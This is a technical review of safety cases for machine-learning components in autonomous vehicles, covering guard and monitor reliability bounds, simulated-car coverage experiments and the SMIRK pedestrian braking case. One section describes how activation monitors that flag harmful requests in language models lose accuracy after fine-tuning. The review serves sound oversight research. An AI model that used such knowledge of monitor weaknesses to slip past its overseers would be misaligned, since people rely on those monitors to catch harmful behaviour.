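Tests can now improve the bound, though slowly. In one of Zhao and colleagues' illustrations, A fails on at most one demand in 10,000, ε is one in a million, and the assessor puts the chance that the guard is truly perfect at 90% or more. The bound on system failure is about 11 in a million after one successful test, 5.7 in a million after 1,000, and 3.5 in a million after 100,000. The assessor must still start with some belief that the guard is truly perfect, because otherwise successful tests don't raise confidence in quasi-perfection either. This requirement rules out a guard built on a neural network if nobody is prepared to believe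 it might never fail.

### The same guard with two different detectors

Suppose engineers fit identical guards to two vehicles and justify a pB of 1 in 100 for each. One vehicle's detector fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and the other's fails on 1 in 100. The table shows the bound with and without an allowance for common faults, and what remains if the guard turns out to have a fault.

| Detector's probability of failure on demand | Failure-free trials needed to support it | Bound with pB = 1 in 100 | Same bound with C = 1 in 100,000 | Bound if the guard is known to be imperfect, ignoring C |
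|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 100 |

Supporting a claim of 1 in a million by testing the whole vehicle would take about three million trials. With the theorem, 30,000 trials of the detector and a careful analysis of the guard could be enough, provided shared faults are rare enough to ignore. This hundredfold reduction in trials is a strong reason to spend effort on a guard's design.

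But a safety case that described only the guard would be the same for both vehicles, even though one vehicle's bound is 100 times the other's, or about ten times once C is included. To use the theorem, engineers need a measured value for the learned component, and a new one whenever they retrain it.

If engineers know that the guard will sometimes miss, pB is 1 and the bound is pA. The guard then doesn't justify a lower failure probability until someone measures its coverage. For example, the campus shuttle's detector missed 2% of the dummies, so the bound is 2%. Only the guard's measured coverage of 30% justifies the lower failure probability of 1.4%, which is 2% × (1 − 0.3).

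Measuring coverage takes many demands because only those on which the main component fails count. By the zero-failure rule, a guard must catch 29 out of 29 such failures to give 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten. A detector that fails on 1 demand in 100 produces 29 failures in about 2,900 demands, but one that fails on 1 in 10,000 needs about 290,000. Testing that second detector and the guard together to the same standard would take about 300,000, so measuring coverage separately saves little testing. Engineers could stage failures, but they would have to show that these resemble the real ones. Retraining can also change which failures remain for the guard to catch, and in one simulated car coverage fell as the driving model improved.

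### Guards that watch continuously

Littlewood and Rushby extend their result from guards that act only in an emergency, such as a reactor's shutdown system, to guards that monitor a machine that is always working. They replace pA with the main channel's failure rate, for example per hour, and add a rate for failures of anything the two channels share, such as a sensor. The rate of undetected failures is then at most the shared rate plus pB times the main channel's own rate. If pB is 1 in 1,000, the guard reduces the unshared part a thousandfold. Aircraft guidelines already allow a similar trade-off, in which a main channel developed to a middling level of rigour can meet the highest level if its monitor is developed to the highest level.

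The extension also covers false alarms, in which the guard activates unnecessarily. Engineers multiply a separate probability that the guard is imperfect by the rate at which an imperfect guard would give false alarms, then weight the result by how serious each one is. When a false alarm is serious, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the probability of imperfection may have to be as low as 1 in 1,000,000. Testing the guard for false alarms could relax this to about 1 in 1,000, so measurement saves a good deal of analysis even for a very simple guard.

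An accident in May 1997 shows how dangerous a false alarm can be. An American Airlines Airbus A300 had entered a series of stalls and was rolling violently when a monitor reset part of its electronics, blanking the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as designed, so no proof about its program would have revealed a problem.

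Designers can also disable a good guard because they fear false alarms. In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. A separate device checked for low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid unnecessary warnings. They themselves would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

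Littlewood and Rushby conclude that "a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties that it monitors". A property such as roll rate or image brightness indicates danger better on some occasions than on others, so they say engineers must assess how well it does so in terms of reliability, not perfection. This is a considerable concession in a paper about possibly perfect guards. An engineer might prove that the shuttle's program compares brightness correctly, but would still have to measure how often unusual brightness accompanies a missed pedestrian.

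### How much credit to give the learned component

Twelve years later, Bloomfield and Rushby considered how far this approach, which they call the "dependability perspective", could work for AI. Engineers trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with simpler guards, at least some of which they can verify by conventional methods. In the "trustworthiness perspective", engineers instead seek confidence in the learned components themselves, through careful training, testing and internal restrictions. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum between the two, depending on how much "credit" the safety case takes for the learned component's own behaviour.

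In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, taking no credit means setting pA to 1. The bound is then pB, which is 1 in 100 for the guard in the table. That bound is too weak for a vehicle that meets pedestrians every day, unless engineers also test the guard and show that it would rarely fail even if it had a fault. Taking full credit means relying on pA alone, which testing can support only down to about 1 in 10,000.

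Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the dependability end of the spectrum, and they cite the possibly-perfect result as grounds for very strong claims when a guard uses no machine learning. They also admit that many guards need machine learning. A guard for a self-driving car might use verified physics to check whether each planned manoeuvre is safe, but it also needs pedestrians' positions. If it gets them from the same learned perception as the driving software, and that perception has missed someone, the guard could approve a manoeuvre that hits that person even though its calculations are correct.

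Automatic emergency braking can work without learned perception, but it is crude. Forward collisions are only one of many hazards, and one American study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. The driving software may also have to avoid safe manoeuvres that would set off the brakes. Bloomfield and Rushby describe themselves as "torn" between guards they can verify but that may intervene unacceptably, and guards that behave acceptably but depend on perception they can't verify.

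They propose layers of protection, as in nuclear power, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds and a shutdown system is the last resort. A car could have a learned driving system, a second learned system that concentrates on safety and uses different perception, and conventional emergency braking. For example, the driving system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency system would detect an unidentified obstacle and brake hard. The safety system could prevent the hard braking by changing lanes earlier.

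The emergency brakes provide the formal assurance in this arrangement. The learned layers only have to make hard braking rare enough to tolerate, which is a much easier claim to support. That claim is still about measured performance, as is any claim about the brakes' coverage, which Bloomfield and Rushby say needs careful justification in a self-driving car. They also suggest using several verified guards, each suited to narrow conditions such as slow traffic or an open highway, with a detector that selects the right one. The simplest option is to change the job, for example by running a shuttle on its own isolated track, where it doesn't need sophisticated learned perception.

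### Letting a guard use learned outputs

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to make a verified guard less crude by giving it some help from machine learning. They build on the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller takes over when a complex one is about to do something unsafe. An earlier version for cars used a laser rangefinder and a geometric method guaranteed to detect any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. This guarantee determines the maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the guard can't identify which lane an obstacle is in, so it also brakes for things the car would have passed safely.

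Synergistic Simplex gives the guard the lane boundaries found by the learned software. The guard brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away. Safety standards normally forbid a guard to use such unverified information. Bansal and colleagues prove that the design preserves the original guarantee if neither the learned function nor the obstacle detector that the guard checks uses the other's output. They prohibit the guard from using anything that feeds the obstacle detector, since one fault could then cause errors in both the detector and the guard. They also exclude outputs that depend on the obstacle detector, because their analysis doesn't cover the resulting loop.

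The guarantee is that a missed obstacle alone will not cause a collision, provided that the sensors work, the guard makes no errors, and obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car. It does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road, so it excludes much of the danger for the campus shuttle. Bansal and colleagues call crossing traffic an open problem.

It also assumes that the lane boundaries are right. Bansal and colleagues compare this to assuming that the brakes work, since a car that misjudges its lane is in danger with or without the guard. The comparison is partly fair, but a brief lane error might do no harm by itself and become dangerous only if it makes the guard place an obstacle straight ahead in the next lane.

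Their formulas show how much this can matter. Suppose a lane error alone causes a crash 10% of the time, an unguarded missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time, and a lane error misleads the guard half the time. When the two errors coincide, the probability of a crash is 10% with the older guard, about 50% with the new one and 91% with no guard. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, which is true only if the two errors rarely coincide or lane errors rarely mislead the guard.

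Their definition of independence requires only that neither function uses the other's output. It doesn't limit how often both make errors at the same time. In the experiments, a single driving model produced both the lane boundaries and the obstacle detections from the same camera and laser data, so glare or heavy rain could plausibly cause errors in both.

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic, and made the driving model miss a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unguarded car hit it in all ten runs, but with either the older guard or the new one it stopped in time in all ten. When the obstacle was in the next lane, there were no crashes, but the car finished its route in only one of ten runs with the older guard and seven of ten with the new one. In a separate simulator, the guard also reported the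 obstacle to the planning software so that the car could steer around it, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

The new guard clearly makes fewer unnecessary stops. The runs are much weaker evidence about safety, since ten runs without a collision give 95% confidence only that the probability of a collision per run is below 26%. The safety claim therefore rests on the proof, which holds only if the lane boundaries are right whenever the obstacle detector is wrong. Bansal and colleagues assumed correct lane boundaries in every scenario, so the experiments did not measure how often the boundaries would be wrong.

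## A simulated car whose guard became less effective as its driving model improved

Engineers who can't show that a guard is perfect have to measure its coverage, and measure it again whenever the driving model is retrained. Suppose tests show that a car's guard averts 75% of the crashes its driving model would otherwise cause. The developers retrain the model and find that it would now cause half as many crashes without the guard. If they multiply this new rate by the remaining 25% to get the car's crash rate, they are assuming that the guard is as effective as before. But the guard may avert a smaller share of the retrained model's crashes, even though the guard itself has not changed.

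*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) used a simulator to test the shortcut of measuring a guard's coverage once and applying the result to every later version of the car. If the target is one crash in 100,000 trips and the guard has 90% coverage, each new driving model may cause danger on one trip in 10,000. About 30,000 failure-free trips would support that rate, while testing the whole car would take 300,000. A developer that retrains every month would therefore save more than three million trips a year.

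Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, had already explained why this could go wrong. One of their examples is a program that calculates sines, with a checker that raises an alarm if an answer is above 1, which no sine can be. If one version of the program errs only by giving answers above 1, the checker catches every error. A later version might err half as often, but if its wrong answers are all too small, the checker catches none of them. The checker and the users' questions are the same for both versions, but the checker also receives the program's answers, and those have changed. Littlewood and Rushby's bound avoids this problem only by assuming that an imperfect guard fails whenever the main system does.

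### How the experiment worked

Terrosi and colleagues studied a car in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. A single neural network drove the car. It learned to drive through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training.

The guard used no machine learning and stayed the same throughout. It used a LiDAR (a laser rangefinder), which the driving model did not use. It compared two consecutive scans to track objects in front of the car and estimate how quickly the car was approaching them. It triggered emergency braking if the car came too close to an object to stop safely.

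Each of 150 trips started from a different place in the simulated city and passed through 15 others. The researchers ran every trip at four levels of difficulty: with 30 pedestrians and 15 other vehicles, with twice as many pedestrians, with twice as many vehicles, and with twice as many of both. They made four random variations of each trip at each level, for a total of 2,400 scenarios. Each of the five versions of the model drove every scenario until it crashed or arrived.

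The model first drove each scenario without the guard while the simulator recorded its actions. The simulator then replayed those actions with the guard running. The simulator logged the guard's early alerts as false alarms but ignored them, and let the guard brake only in the last two seconds before the known crash. Two seconds was long enough to detect an obstacle and stop from the car's top speed of 50 kilometres an hour. If the researchers had instead repeated the drive with the guard on, an early false alarm might have slowed the car and kept it from reaching the danger, and they would not have learned whether the guard could handle it.

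### Fewer crashes alone, more with the guard

The models from stages 2 and 5 were the two safest without a guard. The table compares them, and its last column gives the crash rate that the shortcut predicts for stage 5 from the coverage measured at stage 2.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the guard, stage 2 → 5 | Coverage, stage 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with the guard, stage 2 → 5 | Shortcut's prediction for stage 5 |
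|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 | 0.070 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 | 0.086 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 | 0.128 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 | 0.143 |
| Average | 0.60 → 0.42 | 0.75 → 0.58 | 0.154 → 0.174 | 0.107 |

With twice the vehicles, the stage 2 model alone crashed 0.69 times per kilometre. The guard failed to avert 25% of those crashes, leaving 0.173 per kilometre (0.69 × 0.25). The stage 5 model alone crashed 0.51 times per kilometre, but the guard failed to avert 40% of those crashes, leaving 0.204 (0.51 × 0.40). The stage 5 model therefore crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 model without the guard, but 18% more often with it.

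The multiplication is sound if the coverage comes from the same version of the model. The shortcut multiplies the new model's 0.51 by the old model's 25% and gets 0.128. Averaged over the four levels, it predicts 0.107 crashes per kilometre where 0.174 occurred, an underestimate of 39%. A safety case that makes a claim about coverage therefore has to name the version of the learned component on which engineers measured it.

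### Which crashes the training removed

Over 100 kilometres in normal traffic, the stage 2 model alone would crash 50 times, and the guard would avert 38 of those crashes and miss 12. The stage 5 model alone would crash 29 times, and the guard would avert about 16 or 17 and miss 12 or 13. The guard became less effective because training removed 21 crashes overall but did not reduce the number that the guard missed. With twice as many vehicles, the crashes that the guard averted fell from 52 to 31, while those it missed rose from 17 to 20.

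The driving model had learned to deal with dangers that the guard could already handle, and the errors that remained were harder for the guard. Terrosi and colleagues do not report what kinds of crash were involved. A guard that tracks objects ahead, for example, would probably cope well with a car drifting towards a parked van but badly with a pedestrian who steps out at the last moment.

Similar effects can arise when developers debug two conventional programs that back each other up. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) gives the example of back-to-back testing, in which developers run both programs on the same inputs and investigate any disagreement. Both programs become more reliable, but errors they share produce no disagreement, so a growing proportion of the remaining failures affects both. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether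 using the guard's alerts to train the driving model would worsen the guard's loss of coverage. It plausibly would, because training on the alerts would help the model with precisely the dangers the guard can detect.

### How far to trust the result

The evidence that coverage fell is stronger than the evidence that the car became more dangerous. Each coverage figure comes from at most 600 crashes, since a trip could have only one. A rough calculation on that basis suggests that the fall from 0.75 to 0.60 was much larger than chance would explain, but an 18% rise in crashes at one level of difficulty could be due to chance. The rise in normal traffic could even be due to rounding. However, crashes rose at all four levels, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the average rise of 13%.

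The result also depends on which stages are compared. With the guard on, the stage 5 car crashed less than the stage 1 car at every level. Of the 16 comparisons between consecutive stages at the same level, only one shows the car crashing less without the guard but more with it. From stage 3 to stage 4, with twice the pedestrians, crashes fell from 0.68 to 0.64 per kilometre without the guard and rose from 0.204 to 0.218 with it.

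The same researchers, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2021), had also seen coverage hold steady in preliminary results they presented under the same title at an Italian workshop. Coverage over five stages of training was 0.75, 0.82, 0.75, 0.77 and 0.74. The guard's precision fell from 0.63 to 0.10, as its false-alarm rate doubled and real crashes became rarer.

All five models in the 2022 study came from a single training run, so nobody knows how often another run would produce the same pattern. The models also drove very badly, with even the best crashing about once every 3.4 kilometres in normal traffic. This gave the researchers plenty of crashes to count, but a nearly finished car may make quite different errors.

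Another limitation of the experiment is that the guard could prevent crashes but never cause one. With twice the vehicles, it gave a false alarm in 0.8% of the simulator's time steps at stage 5, twice the share at stage 1. At ten steps a second, that is one every 12 or 13 seconds on average. A real car that braked so often would sometimes be hit from behind, which Terrosi and colleagues say happens frequently in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. They add that a better driving model might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that would trigger risky braking by the guard. The experiment could therefore have understated the harm that an unchanged guard can do after the driving model is retrained.

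Terrosi and colleagues do not offer their numbers as estimates for real cars. They say the experiment does not prove that such "nasty surprises" will be common or that they will be rare, only that a safety case may not assume they are rare or impossible. A single crude simulated car is enough to support that conclusion. The shortcut depends on coverage not falling far enough to matter, so a developer who wants to use it now has to give a reason to believe it won't.

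### A later test on language models

No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest independent work concerns activation monitors, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to flag, for example, harmful requests. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained such monitors on two openly available models, froze the monitors, and then altered the models in up to twelve ways. Duan scored each monitor by the chance that it ranks a random example it should flag above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor would score 1.

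After fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), between 43% and 54% of the monitors lost at least 0.05 on this score, depending on the method, and about 14% became too poor to use. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to reduce the computing needed, caused a loss of that size in at most about 3% of cases and made no monitor unusable. Losses also varied with the monitor's purpose. Monitors for personal information had large losses in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for those that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

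Fine-tuning had moved the internal signals that the monitors read. New monitors that Duan trained on the altered models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. The guard in the simulated car read nothing from inside the driving model, so retraining could not have harmed it in this way. Duan used the same test prompts before and after each update, so the tests could not show whether an updated model made new kinds of error. Engineers therefore need to check both that a guard can still read its signals and that it can handle the new model's mistakes.

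Duan's results suggest that some updates need less checking than others. A program that predicted which monitors would deteriorate found the failures much faster than random checking did. In a separate test, an adjustment that needed no labelled examples repaired all 111 cases that needed it. But Duan recommends spot checks even after quantization, and says that the predictions must not replace measurement.

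### What it costs to measure again

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to assess the learned component and its guard together, quantitatively, after every change to the component. They acknowledge that this takes much more work than assessing the two separately. Strigini's *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate of one death per 100 million miles, which is about the rate for human drivers. A hundred cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If developers had to restart the count after every retraining, they could not finish before the next update.

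Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, also think that repeating substantial road tests for each version is unaffordable. They calculate how much the old version's record can contribute if an assessor has confidence φ that the new version is no less safe, however safe the old one was. The assessor must also have some prior confidence that each version's failure probability is below a strict level ε. If the old version has a very long record without failures, and the new one then passes n trials, the confidence that the new version's failure probability is at most p is at least:

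φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With φ at 90%, ε at 1 in 10,000 and p at 1 in 1,000, reaching 95% confidence takes about 830 new trials, compared with about 3,000 under the zero-failure rule. The saving depends on φ applying no matter how safe the old version was. Under a weaker assumption about improvement, more good experience with the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one, because in the worst case the new version is worse precisely when the old one was excellent.

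Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give an example in which the stronger assumption is reasonable. Engineers add an independent guard to an unchanged system, so the new system can fail only where the old one did. Retraining a model beneath an unchanged guard does not guarantee this. An assessor might have been right that the driving model was safer at stage 5 than at stage 2, but wrong to believe that the guarded car was safer too.

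The reduction in new testing can also be modest. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving. In its example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

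Simulation is the easiest way to repeat a joint test. Ferreira and colleagues describe other researchers who replay the same scenarios with and without a guard, counting both the dangers it averts and its unnecessary interventions. They also cite evidence that simulating the whole system reveals safety violations that tests of the learned component alone miss. The complete experiment with the five driving models took 24,000 runs, counting each replay, and a developer could repeat something similar after every update. The test would need more runs as the car improved, because a better model crashes less often and the guard should face the same number of crashes each time.

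## The safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for a simulated car. Its developers, a group of Swedish companies and researchers, published the program, the images, the test results and a complete safety case for the learned component. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) tested the detector with and without its guard on the same images, so anyone can compare the argument about the guard with the measurements.

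SMIRK assists a human driver, who stays in charge of the car. It runs only in a commercial driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They limited its operating domain to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres an hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

### From radar signal to braking

A radar detects an object ahead, and SMIRK calculates how soon the car would hit it if both kept their present speed and direction. If the time is under four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to a detector, a small version of YOLO trained on simulated pedestrians. If the detector finds no pedestrian, SMIRK does nothing.

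If the detector reports a pedestrian, the guard checks the part of the image around the detection, mainly with an autoencoder. This is a network that compresses an image to a small set of numbers, here about a thirtieth of the original size, and then rebuilds the image from them. It should rebuild an image well only if the image resembles its training data. The guard rejects the detection if the average squared difference between the original and the copy exceeds 0.004. A few fixed rules then reject physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes with full force.

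SMIRK's guard is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. When the guard fires, the car does not brake and the driver has to deal with whatever is ahead, whereas the campus shuttle stops when its guard fires. SMIRK's guard runs only after a detection, so it cannot help a pedestrian whom the detector has missed. If it raises a false alarm, SMIRK ignores a real person, and it continues to do so because it treats an object that the guard has rejected once as an anomaly in every later image.

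### The six stages of AMLAS

The developers followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, each of which produces one part of the safety case:

1. Scoping. Engineers describe the system and its operating domain, and decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must satisfy.
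2. Requirements. They translate these into measurable requirements on the model's performance and on its robustness to changing conditions. Experts or simulations then check the translation.
3. Data. They specify what the data must contain and assemble three separate sets, for development, for the developers' own tests and for independent verification.
4. Learning. They train candidate models, select one that passes the internal tests and record the reasons for their choices.
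5. Verification. People who did not develop the model test it on data that the developers have not seen.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the model in the whole system and test it in realistic scenarios. They also show that the system monitors for errors and responds to them acceptably.

One company led the training of SMIRK's detector and another led the verification. The developers trained the detector on three of the simulator's eight human figures, two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and used two more for internal tests. They kept the other three, a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, for verification. Each figure walked or ran through the same 616 scenarios.

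AMLAS requires measured performance, but general accuracy is not enough. Hawkins and colleagues want requirements that concern the outputs that the hazard analysis identified as dangerous, "not just generic performance measures". In their example, misreading a 40 mph speed sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30, but an accuracy score counts each as one error. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, made the same distinction in an earlier version of the method. Its central claim is that the model satisfies requirements reflecting its contribution to the safety of the whole system, and the test evidence has to show that it does.

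### Turning a hazard into a number

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the translation with a self-driving car that might miss a stop sign and enter a junction at speed. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, then divide by the number of signs the car will meet over that distance. With invented figures of one acceptable miss and 200 signs per 1,000 miles, the car could miss at most one sign in 200.

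The camera photographs each sign many times, so the engineers next work out how many of those images the driving software needs. They also calculate how far away detection must begin for the car to stop comfortably. Paterson and colleagues conclude that stop signs must be detected in 95% of images taken within 80 metres. They convert this requirement, along with limits on false detections and position errors, into a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

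They do not show the arithmetic behind either figure, and the figures may leave out information that matters for safety. If the 95% is an average over all signs, a detector could reach it by detecting 19 out of 20 signs in every image where they appear and never detecting the other one. The car would then run one stop sign in 20. Mean average precision is a benchmark score, and Adelard's templates describe such scores as hard to relate to failures on the road.

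SMIRK's developers identified two hazards at a workshop. Missing a pedestrian could easily be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking, where the system brakes without reason, can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance of counteracting it. The developers therefore require SMIRK to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. To meet the "if" condition, the machine learning component must identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates less than four seconds to a collision. To meet the "only if" condition, it must reject input that does not resemble the training data. That second requirement is questionable, because a real pedestrian can also look unlike the training data.

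The distances in the detailed requirements fit the physical situation. At 70 kilometres an hour a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, and most of the limits apply within 80 metres. The permitted error rates have a weaker basis. Borg and colleagues took the 93% target for finding pedestrians from an example in the AMLAS guidance, which states that its examples are only for clarification. They adapted other limits from earlier research. They say they validated the 93% target in a feasibility study and system tests, but they do not calculate how many people a car would hit if its detector only just met the limits. SMIRK's requirements therefore address the right dangers but do not show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

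### Measured results

The table gives the main results on the verification images.

| Requirement | Detector alone | Detector with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a pedestrian in at least 93% of images, within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses a pedestrian in at most 7% of images, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false detections per 100 images, within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| At most 3% of five-image sequences contain two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

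The percentages in the first row are low partly because the total includes images with no pedestrian. The detector found 99.9% of the pedestrians without the guard and about 98% with it. SMIRK also met its two remaining performance requirements. The largest error in a pedestrian's position was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50, and the slowest image took about a twentieth of a second to process, against a limit of a tenth.

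The detector alone produced more false detections than the requirement allowed. It had also exceeded the limit in the internal tests, although the developers had set its confidence threshold to meet that limit on the development images. With the guard, the system met the requirement, because the guard rejected every geometric shape in the test. The few remaining false detections were of real pedestrians around whom the detector had drawn a poor box, so braking for them would have been correct.

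Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but this is doubtful for the fourth. They first state that at most 1% of sequences may contain more than one miss, but they judge their results against a limit of 3% without explaining the change. The detector alone meets both limits, but with the guard it meets only the 3% limit. This matters because the fourth requirement is the only one that covers repeated misses of the same person, which are far more dangerous than isolated ones.

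### Whom the guard rejected

In the internal tests, the guard removed 431 false detections within 80 metres and wrongly rejected 20 images of pedestrians. On the verification images, it removed 307 false detections and wrongly rejected 2,762 images of pedestrians, all of them within 50 metres. The next table covers all distances and shows who was in the images that SMIRK missed.

| Group in the verification images | Images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with guard |
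|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman in business clothes | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Running pedestrians | 58,267 | 716 | 1,882 |
| Walking pedestrians | 149,617 | 3,538 | 5,134 |
| Pedestrians at the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |

The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the guard's 2,762 wrong rejections. All three pedestrians went through the same scenarios, so about a third of the images within 50 metres should show the construction worker. If so, the guard rejected 8% or 9% of those images, which is above the 7% limit on misses. The component still passes because the combined figure for all three pedestrians is 3.2%.

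Borg and colleagues checked one group separately against the limits: children, the group on which the detector made the most errors. SMIRK missed only 0.81% of the images of children within 50 metres. In nearly all the other misses, the child was more than 80 metres away, outside the range of the requirements. The guard, however, had the most difficulty with the construction worker.

His work clothes probably looked unlike anything in the training images. If so, the guard worked as its designers intended by rejecting an unfamiliar input, even though that input was a man in the road. SMIRK also never rechecks a rejected object, so a single wrong rejection in the first image after the four-second alert would cancel automatic braking for the whole encounter.

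Both the detector and the guard did poorly on pedestrians at the edge of the image. The detector missed the pedestrian in 16% of these images, and adding the guard raised the share to 22%. The detector had 165 misses in this group and also 165 misses in total within 50 metres, so these are probably the same images. If so, they show people entering or leaving the camera's view close to the car, when there is little time to brake. Such images are too rare in the test data to affect the overall averages. Borg and colleagues expected this weakness and recorded it in a log of known errors, as AMLAS requires.

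SMIRK's developers dealt with another weakness by limiting the autoencoder to objects at least ten metres away. At closer range it could not reliably distinguish pedestrians from cylinders, which they attribute to a shortage of close-up training images. The limit avoids wrong rejections at that range, but it also removes the autoencoder's protection against ghost braking there.

The developers set the guard's threshold at 0.004 so that it would reject roughly as many validation images as there were images of unfamiliar objects. This rule doesn't limit how many pedestrians the guard may reject. The developers could defend rejecting some pedestrians on the ground that a driver can make up for a missed pedestrian but not for ghost braking. To do so, they would need to say how many missed pedestrians are worth accepting to prevent one ghost braking, and how often the car would meet pedestrians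 and other objects. Pedestrians appeared in 97% of the test images, so those images don't show how often a car would meet pedestrians on a country road.

### The argument for the guard

Borg and colleagues claim in the safety case that the component rejects unfamiliar input and so avoids ghost braking. As evidence, they cite the architecture of the guard, which came out of their earlier research. They cite the same architecture for the claims that SMIRK monitors sufficiently for errors and that it responds acceptably, by not braking and leaving control to the driver.

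Elsewhere, the safety case uses their measurements of the guard to support the claim that the component as a whole meets its requirements. No claim limits the share of real pedestrians that the guard may reject. The architecture and the overall average both look satisfactory, and the problem with the construction worker shows up only when someone counts the guard's rejections by type of pedestrian. A claim that applied the 7% limit to each type would have forced the developers to retrain the guard, change its threshold or exclude road workers from the operating domain.

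### What tests in one simulator can support

The developers also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a geometric shape, chosen so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, would occur at least once. They then repeated all the scenarios with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK started braking for every pedestrian and never braked for a shape.

In two of the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, the car still hit the pedestrian, once at almost its full speed of 16 metres a second. These pedestrians had started only 15 and 20 metres from the car. Both runs counted as passes because the test required SMIRK only to start braking.

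Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real use, 50 successes would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake for less than about 6% of pedestrians. The construction worker appeared in four scenarios, for a total of eight runs including repeats. A system that failed to brake for him 9% of the time would still pass all eight runs nearly half the time.

The tests of ghost braking used easy objects. Borg and colleagues name animals and traffic cones as objects that might make a car brake wrongly, but they tested the guard on plain spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. They acknowledge that this is a serious limit of simulated data, since a scene contains only what someone puts there. The background hardly varied apart from the moving clouds. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and every shape had a simple spherical one. A more realistic radar model might have changed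 the results.

The verification set is also limited, because its 208,884 images show only three people. The number of wrongly rejected images rose from 20 to 2,762 when the people shown changed, so another change could again produce a very different result. Borg and colleagues found in earlier work that similar tests can give considerably different results in two simulators. They have not systematically analysed how their safety case would apply to a real vehicle.

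Hawkins and colleagues require developers who test in simulation to show that the simulator represents the actual operating environment. SMIRK meets this requirement easily because its operating environment is the simulator itself. The safety case can therefore support claims about a simulated car, but a real car would need new data and new deployment tests.

### Revisions of AMLAS in 2025 and 2026

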